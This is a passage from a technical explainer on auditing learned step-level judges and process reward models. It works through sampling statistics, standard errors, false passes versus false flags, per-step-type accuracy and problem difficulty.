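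Emadi's inspections always give the true verdict, but a learned judge can be wrong. It is therefore probably best to inspect steps that have an exact check, such as those that compute intermediate values in an engineering problem. The limit applies to a learner that knows only what the final result reveals about a step's validity. A language model can already recognise many errors from its earlier training, so the limit may be less severe in practice.

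Adding up the verdicts can also hide a failure. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the expected score is 99 out of 100, but the whole solution is right only 37% of the time.

### Auditing the judge

None of these designs makes a judge's error rate known. Someone has to measure it by having people label a sample of steps and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge is right about a share a of n independently chosen steps, the standard error of the estimate is

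√(a·(1 − a) / n)

For 400 steps and a measured accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The true accuracy is then probably between 87% and 93%.

The 400 steps should come from different solutions. A judge that misunderstands a problem may be wrong about several steps in its solution, so ten steps from each of 40 solutions give less information than 400 unrelated ones. The labels also need to be reliable. When experts disagree, as the doctors in FindTheFlaws did, a judge's measured accuracy depends on whose labels we use.

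A judge that passes every step can still have high overall accuracy, so the audit has to report false passes and false flags separately. If 5% of steps are flawed, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 flawed ones. If the judge caught 60% of those, the standard error of that figure would be about 11 percentage points. Labelling extra flagged steps would give a more precise estimate of what share of flags are correct, but it wouldn't find the missed errors, which are all among the steps the judge passed.

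The audit also has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each type of step, because an average can hide a type on which the judge is unreliable. Suppose 320 of the 400 steps are calculations, and the judge assesses 95% of them correctly. The other 80 are choices, such as what to search for next, and it assesses 70% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If training then leads the model to make more choices, until they make up half of its steps, the judge's overall accuracy falls to 82.5% even though its accuracy on each type hasn't changed.

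A PRM's reliability also depends on problem difficulty. In the VeriGate experiments, PRM scores separated right solutions from wrong ones fairly well on ordinary competition problems but much less well on harder ones, where many right solutions scored low. An audit on easy problems would have overstated the PRM's reliability on the hard problems where VeriGate relies on it.

Separate audits need more labels. With only 80 choices in the sample, the standard error of the 70% figure is 5.1 percentage points. Labelling 400 choices would reduce it to 2.3 points.
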